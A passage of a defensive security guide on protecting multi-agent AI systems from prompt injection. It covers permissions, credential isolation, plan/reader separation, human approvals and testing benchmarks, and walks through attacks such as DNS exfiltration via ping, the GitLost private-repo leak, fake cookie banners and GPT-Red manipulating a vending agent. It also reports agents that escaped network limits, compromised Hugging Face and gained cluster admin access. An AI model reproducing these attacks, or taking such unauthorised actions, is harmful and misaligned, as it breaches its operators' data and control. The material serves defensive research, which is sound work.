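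For the applicant job, the program might let the coordinator delegate permission to read one vacancy's records and to send Julie one message. The database agent would receive only the first permission and the notification agent only the second. Both would expire when the job ended, so an agent that later followed an instruction left in its memory could no longer use them. A program outside the models has to issue and check these permissions, since a corrupted coordinator that could set $N$ itself would request every permission.

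The hard part is working out what a task requires. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request needs, and acknowledge that nobody may know that minimum in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes translating a user's words into an enforceable policy as an open research problem. If a user asks an agent not to share "sensitive" data, the meaning of "sensitive" depends on the context, and a task's needs can change as it unfolds. A language model can write the policy, but there is no guarantee that it will match the request. For a routine job like the applicant summary, a developer can avoid the problem by writing the permissions once, by hand.

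### Keeping credentials out of the model's reach

A tool usually needs a credential, such as a password or an access token. An attacker who gets an agent to reveal one can use it from their own computer, where none of the system's checks apply.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that in an early version of the company's hosted agent service, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials. A container is an isolated environment with its own files and network connections. An injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to expose the credentials, which an attacker could then have used to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the credentials for custom tools to a vault outside the container. When Claude calls such a tool, a proxy identifies the session, fetches the credential and makes the call itself. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed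 Agents* describes another arrangement, in which a firewall adds credentials to requests as they leave the container.

Anthropic doesn't rely on narrow permissions alone, because that would mean assuming a limit on what a model can do with a restricted token, and models keep getting more capable. Holding the token in a proxy prevents a corrupted agent from stealing it, but the agent can still request anything the token allows. The applicant system therefore needs both narrow permissions and a hidden token. Each sub-agent's tools should have their own restricted account, with a password that neither the models nor any code they write can read. Separate accounts also let the company cut off one agent without stopping the rest.

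### Isolated code and outgoing connections

Containers are most useful for agents that run code, because malicious code can damage only what is inside the container. They don't protect data that the agent brings in. In a Trail of Bits demonstration, a browsing agent had medical records in its context when it visited a page containing unfinished code. The agent completed the code using the records and passed it to a code-running agent, which ran it and sent the records out. Isolation would have protected the computer, but the records would still have leaked unless it also restricted outgoing connections.

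A list of approved commands or destinations can leave unexpected gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that began with an instruction hidden in a code file. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown computers, but not for `ping`, which tests whether a computer is reachable. Before `ping` contacts a computer by name, the system looks up the address for that name. The attack put stolen keys in the name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker.

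The paper also examines a 2026 incident at OpenAI that involved no outside attacker. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards disabled, agents ran in separate containers with restricted network access. They shared a service for downloading software packages, and found they could also use it to make other internet requests and send messages between containers. The agents then compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

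The network restriction covered the agents' own connections but not the requests the package service made on their behalf. A builder working out what an agent can reach should therefore include every service it can contact and everything those services can do for it.

The paper's summary table attributes all eleven attacks it analyses to information reaching places it shouldn't, and six of them partly to excessive permissions. Permissions control whether an agent may read a file or contact a server, but not whether it may send that file's contents to that server. Information-flow labels are meant to control that.

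### GitHub's staged changes and the GitLost leak

GitHub Agentic Workflows combines most of these measures. The product lets an AI agent do routine work in a code repository, such as answering bug reports or proposing fixes. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the company designed it assuming that an agent will try to read, change and send things it shouldn't.

The agent runs in a container with no credentials, and all its internet traffic passes through a firewall. Most of the host computer's files are read-only to the agent, and some are hidden from it. It can read the repository but not write to it. To post a comment or propose a change, it places the request in a buffer.

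After the agent finishes, other software checks the buffer. It rejects kinds of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, limits the number of proposed changes (to three per run, for example), and removes secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. A separate job with its own permissions then applies what remains. According to GitHub's product page, the agent "does not hold the authority to change" the repository.

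Researchers at the security firm Noma Labs nevertheless got a workflow to leak private data in 2026, in an attack they named GitLost. SecurityWeek reports that the workflow read new issues in an organisation's public repository and commented on them. The researchers wrote an issue with a hidden instruction, and the agent's public comment included a file from one of the organisation's private repositories.

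The workflow had permission to read the private repository and to post a comment, so the attack needed no forbidden action. A filter that removes passwords would miss an ordinary private document. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames an "over-permissioned workflow" and a safeguard that the attacker could bypass through wording. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* repeats the researchers' view that no code fix exists. An organisation can prevent this leak by letting the workflow read only the public repository, though there may be no code fix for the model's tendency to follow instructions. A workflow that needs both kinds of repository requires labels that keep private text out of public comments.

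### Chrome's lists of permitted sites

Browsers normally prevent one website from reading a user's data on another. An agent that browses for a logged-in user can get around this protection by reading a page on one site and typing what it found into another.

Parker describes Google's design for Chrome, which gives the agent two lists for each task: sites it may read, and sites where it may also click and type. If a page contains an advertisement from a site on neither list, Chrome doesn't pass it to the model. The component that decides which sites are relevant never receives web content. Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, since an invented address could carry private data. Chrome can sign in with a saved password, but the model can't access the password.

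The first version tracked only the sites where the agent was allowed to both read and act. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* describes an attack that stole data across sites through the agent in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The researchers found that the conditions for the same attack also existed in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet, provided that an injection got past the model. Even complete lists would leave a gap, because a task that needs both a user's email and an online shop must give the agent access to both sites.

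### SEAgent's rules about how a request arrived

A fixed list of permitted tools doesn't distinguish between an agent acting for its user and one acting for a stranger. Ji and colleagues describe a home system in which a trusted agent controls the door locks. The user installs a browsing agent from an unknown developer, and hidden instructions in the browsing agent make it ask the lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to open the door and obeys.

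SEAgent uses mandatory access control, which sets system-wide rules that individual programs can't relax. For each user request, it builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and document databases involved, and adds an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules. Each rule specifies a path through the graph, the labels that things on the path must have, and whether to allow the tool call, refuse it or ask the user.

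A tool's labels record whether it acts locally, externally or on physical objects, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. They also record whether its results are trustworthy and whether they are personal. Ji and colleagues tested rules that refuse a call in these cases:

| Where the path starts | Where SEAgent refuses to let it end |
| :- | :- |
| A tool that returns unchecked external data | A tool that writes or executes, with moderate or high sensitivity |
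| A tool that returns highly sensitive personal data | The email tool |
| An unchecked document database | Any tool above low sensitivity |
| An unverified agent | Any tool above low sensitivity |

The last rule blocks the attack on the front door because the attack's path starts at the unverified browsing agent and ends at the unlocking tool. The rule applies even though the path passes through the trusted lock agent.

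On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On an extended version of InjecAgent, another test of injected instructions, they succeeded 7% to 80% of the time against an unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack, and again never against SEAgent. But there is little evidence for systems with several agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for the confused-deputy defence, so they tested it only on the front-door example.

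The usability results are mixed. In single-agent tasks, the rules blocked only two legitimate jobs, both of which used three or more tools. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component turned on, its accuracy was 50% in two-tool tasks, compared with 74% for an unprotected agent. It did slightly better than the unprotected agent in one-tool tasks and clearly better in tasks with three or more tools. In the multi-agent usability test, SEAgent completed somewhat more of the users' goals than an unprotected system, but the researchers had switched off the labels and rules, so the test can't show how much legitimate cooperation between agents the rules would block.

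In the applicant example, the result would depend on how someone labels `query_sql`. It reads the company's own database, so "local" seems correct, but then the rule about external data doesn't apply and an applicant's text could still trigger a Slack message. If the label is "external" and Slack counts as moderately sensitive, SEAgent blocks both the injected message and the summary the user asked for, since they follow the same path. The rules can test a tool's arguments, so a builder could add an exception for messages to Julie. SEAgent allows calls that match no rule, so forgetting a rule is dangerous. Blocking those calls by default would be safer, but it would require a rule for every legitimate path.

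### Fourteen attack routes and four defences

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* compares limited permissions with other defences in a system that analyses financial documents. A coordinator directs five agents, which handle retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The researchers wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes, tested them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate for each route. At first, the agents' only protection was a set of security instructions.

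| Where the attack enters | Routes and success rates |
| :- | :- |
| User input | Overriding the instructions (22%), imitating a system message (18%), changing the task (16%) |
| Tool results | Documents (48%), API responses (44%), altered output formats (38%), tool descriptions (42%) |
| Messages between agents | Poisoned reports (36%), flooding the context (28%), imitating a system message (34%), diverting delegated work (26%) |
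| The coordinator's decisions | Sending work to the wrong agent (32%), corrupting the combined result (28%), preventing the job from ending (24%) |

The researchers then tested four defences separately and together. Signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of contributors to each message between agents. Sanitising checks the format and length of messages and uses a classifier to look for instructions. Scoped tools let each agent call only the functions its role requires. Anomaly detection looks for unusual communication patterns. The last column of the table is the unweighted average of the 14 routes.

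| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages | Coordinator | All routes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Security instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Scoped tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

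The paper reports an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but its category figures average 3.2% under the weighting that produces the 31.2% baseline. The improvement can't be divided among the defences because they overlap. Used separately, they lower the rate by 10.2, 13.1, 5.1 and 9.5 points, a total of about 38, but together they lower it by only 28.

Scoped tools rank as the weakest defence in this table by average attack success rate, which doesn't reflect how much harm each successful attack causes. The average counts an agent that misleads its coordinator the same as one that runs code it should never have had access to. The paper reports that scoping stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. The attacks that still succeeded presumably needed no such tool, as when an agent passes on a false report.

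The models date from 2024, and the researchers refined their attacks against the agents' security instructions, not against the four defences. An attacker who adapted to all four would probably succeed more than 3.2% of the time.

### What a signed message proves

A valid signature shows that a message came from the agent that holds the key and that nobody altered it on the way. If the database agent reads an applicant's injected instruction and repeats it in a signed report, the coordinator can verify the signature and still receive the instruction.

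This makes the drop from 31% to 2.8% for attacks through messages hard to interpret. The paper argues that injected text can't forge a signature, which is true when an attacker inserts a false message into the channel. But the paper also defines poisoned reports as the output of an already compromised agent, and such an agent signs its own messages. Builders mainly concerned about injected text in genuine reports shouldn't expect a similar reduction from signatures.

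Proof of identity can even increase harm if a coordinator mistakes it for proof of reliability. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, proving that sub-agents' labels were genuine increased the harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states, "Authentication establishes origin rather than safety or correctness". The paper still supports using signatures to set permissions. A policy might let an agent do more with documentation signed by a known maintainer than with an anonymous web page, as long as the reference monitor still checks each action that follows.

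## Handling tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text

Narrow permissions and fixed plans both require someone to know what a job involves before it starts. This is impossible for some jobs because the untrusted text determines what needs to be done. This is the main objection to separating planning from reading.

### What the request leaves open

A planner can write the whole plan for "summarise this email" without seeing the email. The plan is to fetch the email, have a reader summarise it, and show the user the result. This can still fail if the reader returns a false summary, or if the email says only "see attached" and the plan has no step for attachments. But the planner can't write a useful plan for "do what this email asks" without seeing the email. The email might ask for a payment, a meeting or a file, and a plan that allowed for every possible request would also allow whatever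 an attacker wanted.

Many requests fall between the two. *Trident* (2026) gives an example in which the user's manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email containing an invoice and a few other requests. The user asks an agent to take care of them, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. An attacker has added two lines to the email, one with new bank details and another asking for the guests' dietary and access needs. Both look like further requests from the caterer. A fixed plan blocks both, but it also can't complete the user's task.

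It is unclear how common such tasks are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant's sequence of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. Of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test, FIDES's designers counted 20 as data-dependent, while *AgentDyn* (2026) counts only six that need planning during the task.

### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen seem to be an especially hard case, since what they click depends on what appears. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, nevertheless got a planner to write the whole plan first:

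1. The planner turns the user's request into a program, with branches for the states it expects the screen to be in.
2. When the program runs, an isolated vision model describes the current screen.
3. Another isolated model checks the description against a prediction in the program, such as "a cookie banner is visible".
4. The program takes the matching branch. If that branch contains a click, the vision model supplies the coordinates.

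These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run never used.

Nothing on the screen can add an action that the program doesn't contain, but this guarantee is weaker for clicks than for named tools. `send_email` always sends an email, whereas the effect of a click depends on where it lands. The untrusted vision model chooses that location, so a click might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site.

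The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They first ran three ordinary agents on the 339 tasks that scripts could score, then tried the separated design on the tasks each agent had solved.

| Agent | Solved without separation | Of these, solved with separation on the first attempt | Solved in at least one of five attempts |
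| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |

According to the paper's abstract, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure is based on five attempts and depends on having a way to identify the successful one. With a single attempt, Claude retained 28%. The baseline was also low because the researchers limited the ordinary agents to 15 steps. However, the comparison is slightly unfair to the separated design, because an ordinary agent would probably also fail some of the tasks it had solved if it tried them again.

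The abstract's other claim, an improvement of up to 19% for small models, is based on comparing results after three attempts with results after one. On the first attempt, the separated version of UI-TARS solved 51 of the 339 tasks, and the ordinary version solved 60.

Planning more branches in advance is possible, but it greatly reduces how much work the agent completes. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The plan fails when the screen enters a state the planner didn't foresee, and weaker planners left out more of the necessary fallbacks.

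### Branch steering

Suppose a user asks an assistant to order printer paper from the usual shop, or from a second shop if the first has run out. Anyone who can edit the first shop's page can send the order to the second by changing the stock notice. This is branch steering, where untrusted data determines which of the plan's allowed steps the assistant takes. It is harmless here because the user approved both shops, but every fallback a planner adds gives an attacker another branch to target.

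Foerster and colleagues demonstrated two attacks of this kind. Many websites show a cookie notice, so most browsing plans include a step to find and dismiss one. The researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the vision model returned its position. The program then made its planned click, which opened a page the attacker controlled. In the other attack, small changes to a banner's pixels made the vision model choose the wrong link on a medical website and give a plausible reason for the choice. The researchers computed those changes using the internals of UI-TARS, an open model, so the attack would be harder to build against a model whose weights are secret.

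One remedy compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure. This caught the fake notice in a standard advertisement, which the page labels as an ad, but missed it in a format that lets the advertiser write that part of the page. Another remedy used a second, independent model to check the answer. That model had difficulty distinguishing fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate work, and it missed the altered banner even on a very strict setting. This check raised token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

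Policies on tools offer better protection where they apply. A rule can limit who receives an email, but limiting clicks requires knowing what is under the pointer. If a service offers both a screen and a set of named functions, a builder should use the functions.

### Failures without an attacker

As the multi-CaMeL tests showed, a plan made in advance can also fail in ordinary use, because a needed step becomes apparent only after a tool returns or because a sub-agent supplies data for the wrong date or machine. Adding branches to the plan helps with a missing step only when the planner can anticipate that step. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to plot last week's sales and plans a particular call to a billing service. If the service has changed its interface, the plan can include a branch for looking up the new documentation, but the planner can't write the next call until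 it knows what the documentation contains.

Peters-Gill and colleagues published a run in which the sub-agent's code could have substituted one site's data for another's without anyone noticing. The user wanted the sensors on a chiller at a site called MAIN. If MAIN had been missing from the list of sites, the code would have used the first site on the list instead. Its final check compared the answer with the sensor names it had retrieved, not with the site the user had asked for.

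If the coordinator's program compares such details with the request, it will catch an honest substitution but not a false date that an attacker has written into the data.

### Replanning from restricted answers

A system can let the planner choose each step after learning a limited amount about the untrusted content, rather than fixing every step in advance. *Trident* divides the work among three models. The planner proposes actions without seeing untrusted text, and a reader answers its questions about that text. A third model writes the task's permissions from the user's request and the company's standing rules, and finishes before anything opens the email. An ordinary program checks all three.

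The planner requests two facts about the caterer's email, whether there is an invoice and which of three suppliers on file sent it. The amount and a draft reply come back as opaque variables. The agent then looks up the supplier in the company's own records. A template in the standing rules permits one payment of up to $5,000, and only to the account in those records. The agent can't pay the attacker's account because that account number came from the email, and it can't send the guest list to an address that isn't Jane's or the supplier's.

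The program counts what the planner learns. It charges the reader's answers to an influence budget of $\beta$ bits, and any success or failure notice that an attacker could affect to a feedback budget of $\sigma$ bits. If everything else stays the same, including the user's decisions and the models' random choices, an attacker can bring about at most

$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

different sequences of visible actions. The proof is sound, but the limit is loose. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 of feedback, and even 24 bits allow about 17 million sequences. *Trident* attributes its test results to the hidden text, the permissions and user review, since the budgets were set too high to stop anything.

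Its designers built a test of 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on untrusted content. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 and then Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers chose both models partly because newer models resist the standard attacks.

| System | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed if the user approves everything | Approval requests per run |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
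| No defence | 20.2%, 58.9% | 68.1%, 12.9% | None |
| CaMeL | 9.8%, 8.8% | 0%, 0% | None |
| FIDES | 5.1%, 3.3% | 0.1%, 0% | None |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6%, 75.2% | 6.5%, 6.0% | 1.19, 1.46 |
| Trident | 54.2%, 64.4% | 4.1%, 3.4% | 0.91, 1.18 |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals were safe but nearly useless on these tasks. With approvals, FIDES did better than Trident on the stronger model. However, its planner read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of those runs, and after that the user's review was the only check. No attack succeeded against either system if the user rejected every request that named the attacker's target.

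Trident performed worst on the 18 tasks where the next action depended on untrusted text, completing only 22% to 41% of attacked runs, depending on the model. On three tasks of the form "do what this email says", 14% to 28% of attacks would have succeeded if the user had approved everything. Trident costs $0.10 to $0.24 per task, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent.

It matters that the model writing the permissions never reads the untrusted text. Progent, which updates its permissions after reading tool results, let through 7% to 42% of attacks on the same test when the user approved every update.

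This kind of replanning conflicts with multi-CaMeL's rule that no message to a sub-agent may depend on a tool's output. Once the coordinator receives the name of the supplier that sent an invoice, that information will affect its later messages. A builder who wants both replanning and the rule would have to make an exception for restricted answers and count the bits of information they carry across the whole system.

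### Trusting a value on purpose

A user can also decide that specific untrusted data is safe to act on. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an email with a ten-item to-do list. A system that checks every action would interrupt the user ten times. The paper's agent, Prudentia, can ask once whether to trust the email and, if the user agrees, do all ten tasks.

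If the user trusts a whole email and overlooks one of the requests in it, the agent will carry out that request too, without asking. It is safer to trust only the smallest piece of data the task needs, such as one account number, and to record that data, its source, the task and who approved it. A reviewer can then find the decision later, as with LLMbda's `endorse`.

On AgentDojo with the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). Some of the reduction in human decisions came from telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it could avoid violating the policies. Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests and assumed that people would answer them correctly, so the test does not measure how carefully people would review them.

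### What people do with approval requests

Approving an exact action is narrower than trusting a value, because the user sees the tool, the recipient and the content, and permits that call once. Approval takes the user's time and attention, and it fails when the user approves without understanding the request.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without a software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

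Standing rules did worst of the three approaches. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The group that had to approve each action did best. It blocked 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions than the standing-rules group, but these figures imply that it still let roughly 40% through. The unrequested actions came from the agent's own overreach, so the study doesn't measure how well people spot actions caused by an attacker.

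Reports of real accidents show similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Because the study examined only accidents, it can't measure how many others the prompts prevented.

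In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that even software practitioners' scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. That would help when a coordinator responds to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing.

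Even a careful reader can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an email can carry stolen data in characters that the screen doesn't display. Most approval requests are also legitimate, which encourages people to approve them by habit. In Trident's attacked runs, only 6% to 9% of requests showed the attacker's action, and the share would be far lower in a company that is rarely attacked. Builders should therefore ask for approval rarely, and show what the action will change and which parts of it came from an untrusted source.

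### Choosing a method for three requests

Some tasks are better left to a person. This gives up the time the agent was meant to save, and a person can also fall for a forged invoice. But an employee can call the supplier to check, and an attacker can't use tools that no agent has access to.

A builder can choose among these methods by asking the following questions in order:

1. Does the request determine every action and every important argument? If so, fix the plan before reading anything.
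2. Is only a value missing? Take it from a trusted record if one exists. Otherwise, have someone approve that value for that task.
3. Are the possible next steps few and known? Write them as branches, and assume that an attacker will choose the worst one.
4. Does the content decide how many steps there are, or their order? Let the planner replan from restricted answers, under permissions written before anything reads the content.
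5. Does the request say only where to look? Ask the user to make it more specific, or leave the task to a person.

Whichever method applies, a person should approve the exact action if it would be costly and hard to undo.

The first question is enough for a request to summarise an email. The plan fetches the email and any attachments, and a reader model with no tools writes the summary. The program removes links and images from the summary before showing it, and nobody has to approve any step. The summary may be false, so the user should open the original email before acting on the summary.

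The steps for paying a supplier's invoice are known in advance, but the account and the amount are not. The account should come from the company's records. The amount usually has to come from the invoice, so the program compares it with the purchase order and enforces a maximum. A person then approves the payment on a screen that marks the amount as coming from the email. If the invoice gives a different account, the program stops, and an employee calls the supplier on the number already on file. A forged invoice could still cause an overpayment, but the money would go to the real supplier. A new supplier has no record, so a person should create one before the program pays.

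A request to apply a software fix from a web page is the hardest of the three because the untrusted text specifies the action itself. If the fix is only an upgrade, the reader can pick a version from the package's official list. Otherwise, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest giving the coding agent a description of the functions involved in a strict format, such as one that limits names to 30 characters. The agent then writes its own code without seeing the page's explanations or examples, which makes the agent less useful.

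If the job needs the page's actual code, the program should run it only in a container with no credentials or outgoing connections, and a developer should read every changed line before the code leaves the container. The developer should look closely at any new package, since a corrupted agent can add a malicious one that someone later installs. Passing tests show that the fix works, but it could still do something else as well. If nobody on the team can judge the code, the agent shouldn't apply it.

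## Testing the system and reading the results

After a builder chooses a method for each kind of request, someone has to check that the finished system behaves as designed. The map of routes from outside text to dangerous tools shows where to test.

### Each boundary, then the whole chain

A boundary is any point where text passes from one part of the system to another. In the applicant example, text passes from the database rows to the database agent, from its report to the coordinator, from the coordinator's message to the notification agent, and from that agent to its tools. A tester can check most of this without writing a single attack:

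1. Put a harmless marker, such as a made-up word, in a record that an applicant could have written.
2. Run an ordinary request and search the logs for the marker. It may appear in a reader's context or inside a stored variable. If the design hides untrusted text from the planner and the marker appears in the planner's context, the separation has failed.
3. Replace each reader and sub-agent in turn with a short script that returns the worst answer its format allows and requests calls it shouldn't be able to make. The surrounding program should refuse those calls.
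4. Run the complete system with real attack texts, from the user's request to the final action.
5. Repeat the fourth step with the same tasks and attacks but with the protection turned off.

The scripts matter because a reader might drop the marker from its summary by chance, which would make an open route look closed. The run without protection shows how much of a low attack rate is due to the defence rather than the model.

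An experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues shows why testers need to check both the individual boundaries and the whole chain. They rebuilt the OMNI-LEAK system with CaMeL in every agent. The database attack failed in all five runs, and the system still answered every ordinary query correctly. The attack requires the database agent to make an extra query to the private table, but that agent's planner never sees the injected text. Yet the same protection failed in the applicant example, where the coordinator copied injected text into its message to the notification agent. A tester who had checked only the database agent would have approved a system that could email applicants' details to a stranger.

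The tester should repeat the whole procedure after any change to the models, tools, sub-agents or connecting software. Replacing the sub-agents' model was enough to make the OMNI-LEAK email attacks work against a coordinator that had resisted all of them.

### Three scores for every run

A single pass or fail hides too much. The tester should record separately whether a harmful action took place, whether private data reached anyone or anything that shouldn't have it, and whether the user's task was completed correctly:

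| What happened in the run | Harmful action | Data exposure | Task success |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The notification agent emailed the records to an outsider and sent Julie a correct summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The database agent copied a private table into its report, but no agent sent it on | No | Yes | Yes |
| An applicant's text removed his rivals from Julie's summary | No | No | No |
| Every agent refused to do anything | No | No | No |

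A tester who looked only at the final action would count the second run as a success for the defence, even though the private data is now one step from an agent that can send it. The fourth run is secure but useless. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes how the company trains models against an automated attacker, makes the same point about models that look safer because they refuse more. In that training, the defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task.

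Testers should score each run using the tools' own records and the final state of the data. The coordinator's reply to the user is poor evidence because it can falsely report success if the coordinator has been corrupted.

### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo, the source of many of the attack rates in earlier sections, scores runs in this way. It has simulated settings, such as an office or a bank account, each with its own tools and data. Each legitimate task pairs a user's request with a small program that checks whether the agent fulfilled it. Each attacker's goal, such as moving money to a particular account, also has its own checking program. Some data fields, such as the body of an email, have slots for injected text.

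To run a test, the software pairs a task with a goal, wraps the goal in standard attack wording and places it where the agent should come across it while doing the task. Both checking programs then examine the result. They are ordinary code, so no language model has to judge the outcome. The benchmark reports task success without an attack, task success under attack, and attack success.

The standard wordings are fixed, which makes results easy to compare but limits what can be concluded from them. The people who wrote the wordings didn't know which defence would be tested, so they didn't look for its weak points. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that the latest adaptive attacks easily get past defences with a previously reported attack success rate of zero.

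Fixed tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company dropped two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them. GPT-5.5 has also saturated MultiAgentDojo, which reuses AgentDojo's single-agent attacks.

A fixed test is still worth running after every change, because a bad result is a quick sign that something has broken. If the result is good, testers should move on to harder tests.

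### Attackers who adapt

In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responds, revises the text and tries again. The attacker can be a person or a model, and should know how the defence works, since real attackers may find out. The test should run on a copy of the system with invented data and accounts that can't affect anyone.

The results depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, so the tester should fix that number in advance and report it. It is useful to give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. OpenAI uses the stricter standard, under which a single success counts as a failure for the model, in one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model give help it should refuse. If the attacker gets $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all $n$.

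Automated attackers can now find more weaknesses than people. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its attacking model, against defending models that learned at the same time. In a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. A defence that only people have attacked may therefore be much weaker than it appears.

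OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation of the machine, then applied what it had learned to the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Attackers who can practise elsewhere may need few attempts on the real system, so its owner can't count on a long series of failed attempts as a warning.

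### The public competition

Dziemian and colleagues organised a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They reported on 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each scenario, the participant could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider might control, such as a product review or a comment in a code repository, and the agent then took a single turn.

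An attack counted as successful only if the agent met the scenario's criteria, which nearly always required it to take the harmful action and conceal it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model judged the reply. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and no model was immune. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

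The concealment requirement makes these rates lower than the rate of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other criteria in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. An honest report afterwards only partly helps a company whose data has already gone to a stranger.

In other ways, the rates overstate the danger. Real attackers seldom see the user's conversation or know the agent's tools, so Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to fool. However, GPT-Red later did far better than the human participants, and an attacker who could respond to the agent over several turns might too.

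An average success rate can hide weak points. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded about 60 times. Those successes reached 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, whereas successes spread evenly at random would have reached about 30. Some of this concentration may reflect where participants put their effort, but a builder should still look at the results for each route as well as the overall rate.

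The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. If testers can get attacks that beat strong models, they will learn more from those than from a larger set that beat only weak ones. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the same model they had beaten, so one run per attack isn't enough.

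Robustness had only a weak correlation with scores on a hard science test ($r = -0.31$, which could easily be chance). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini. A builder can't assume that a more capable replacement model will resist injections better.

The competition's results go out of date quickly, as its organisers expected. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan, which hosts the competition, ran further rounds up to August 2026. It then opened a public bug bounty for attacks on production agents, including the software around the model.

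### Developers' own figures

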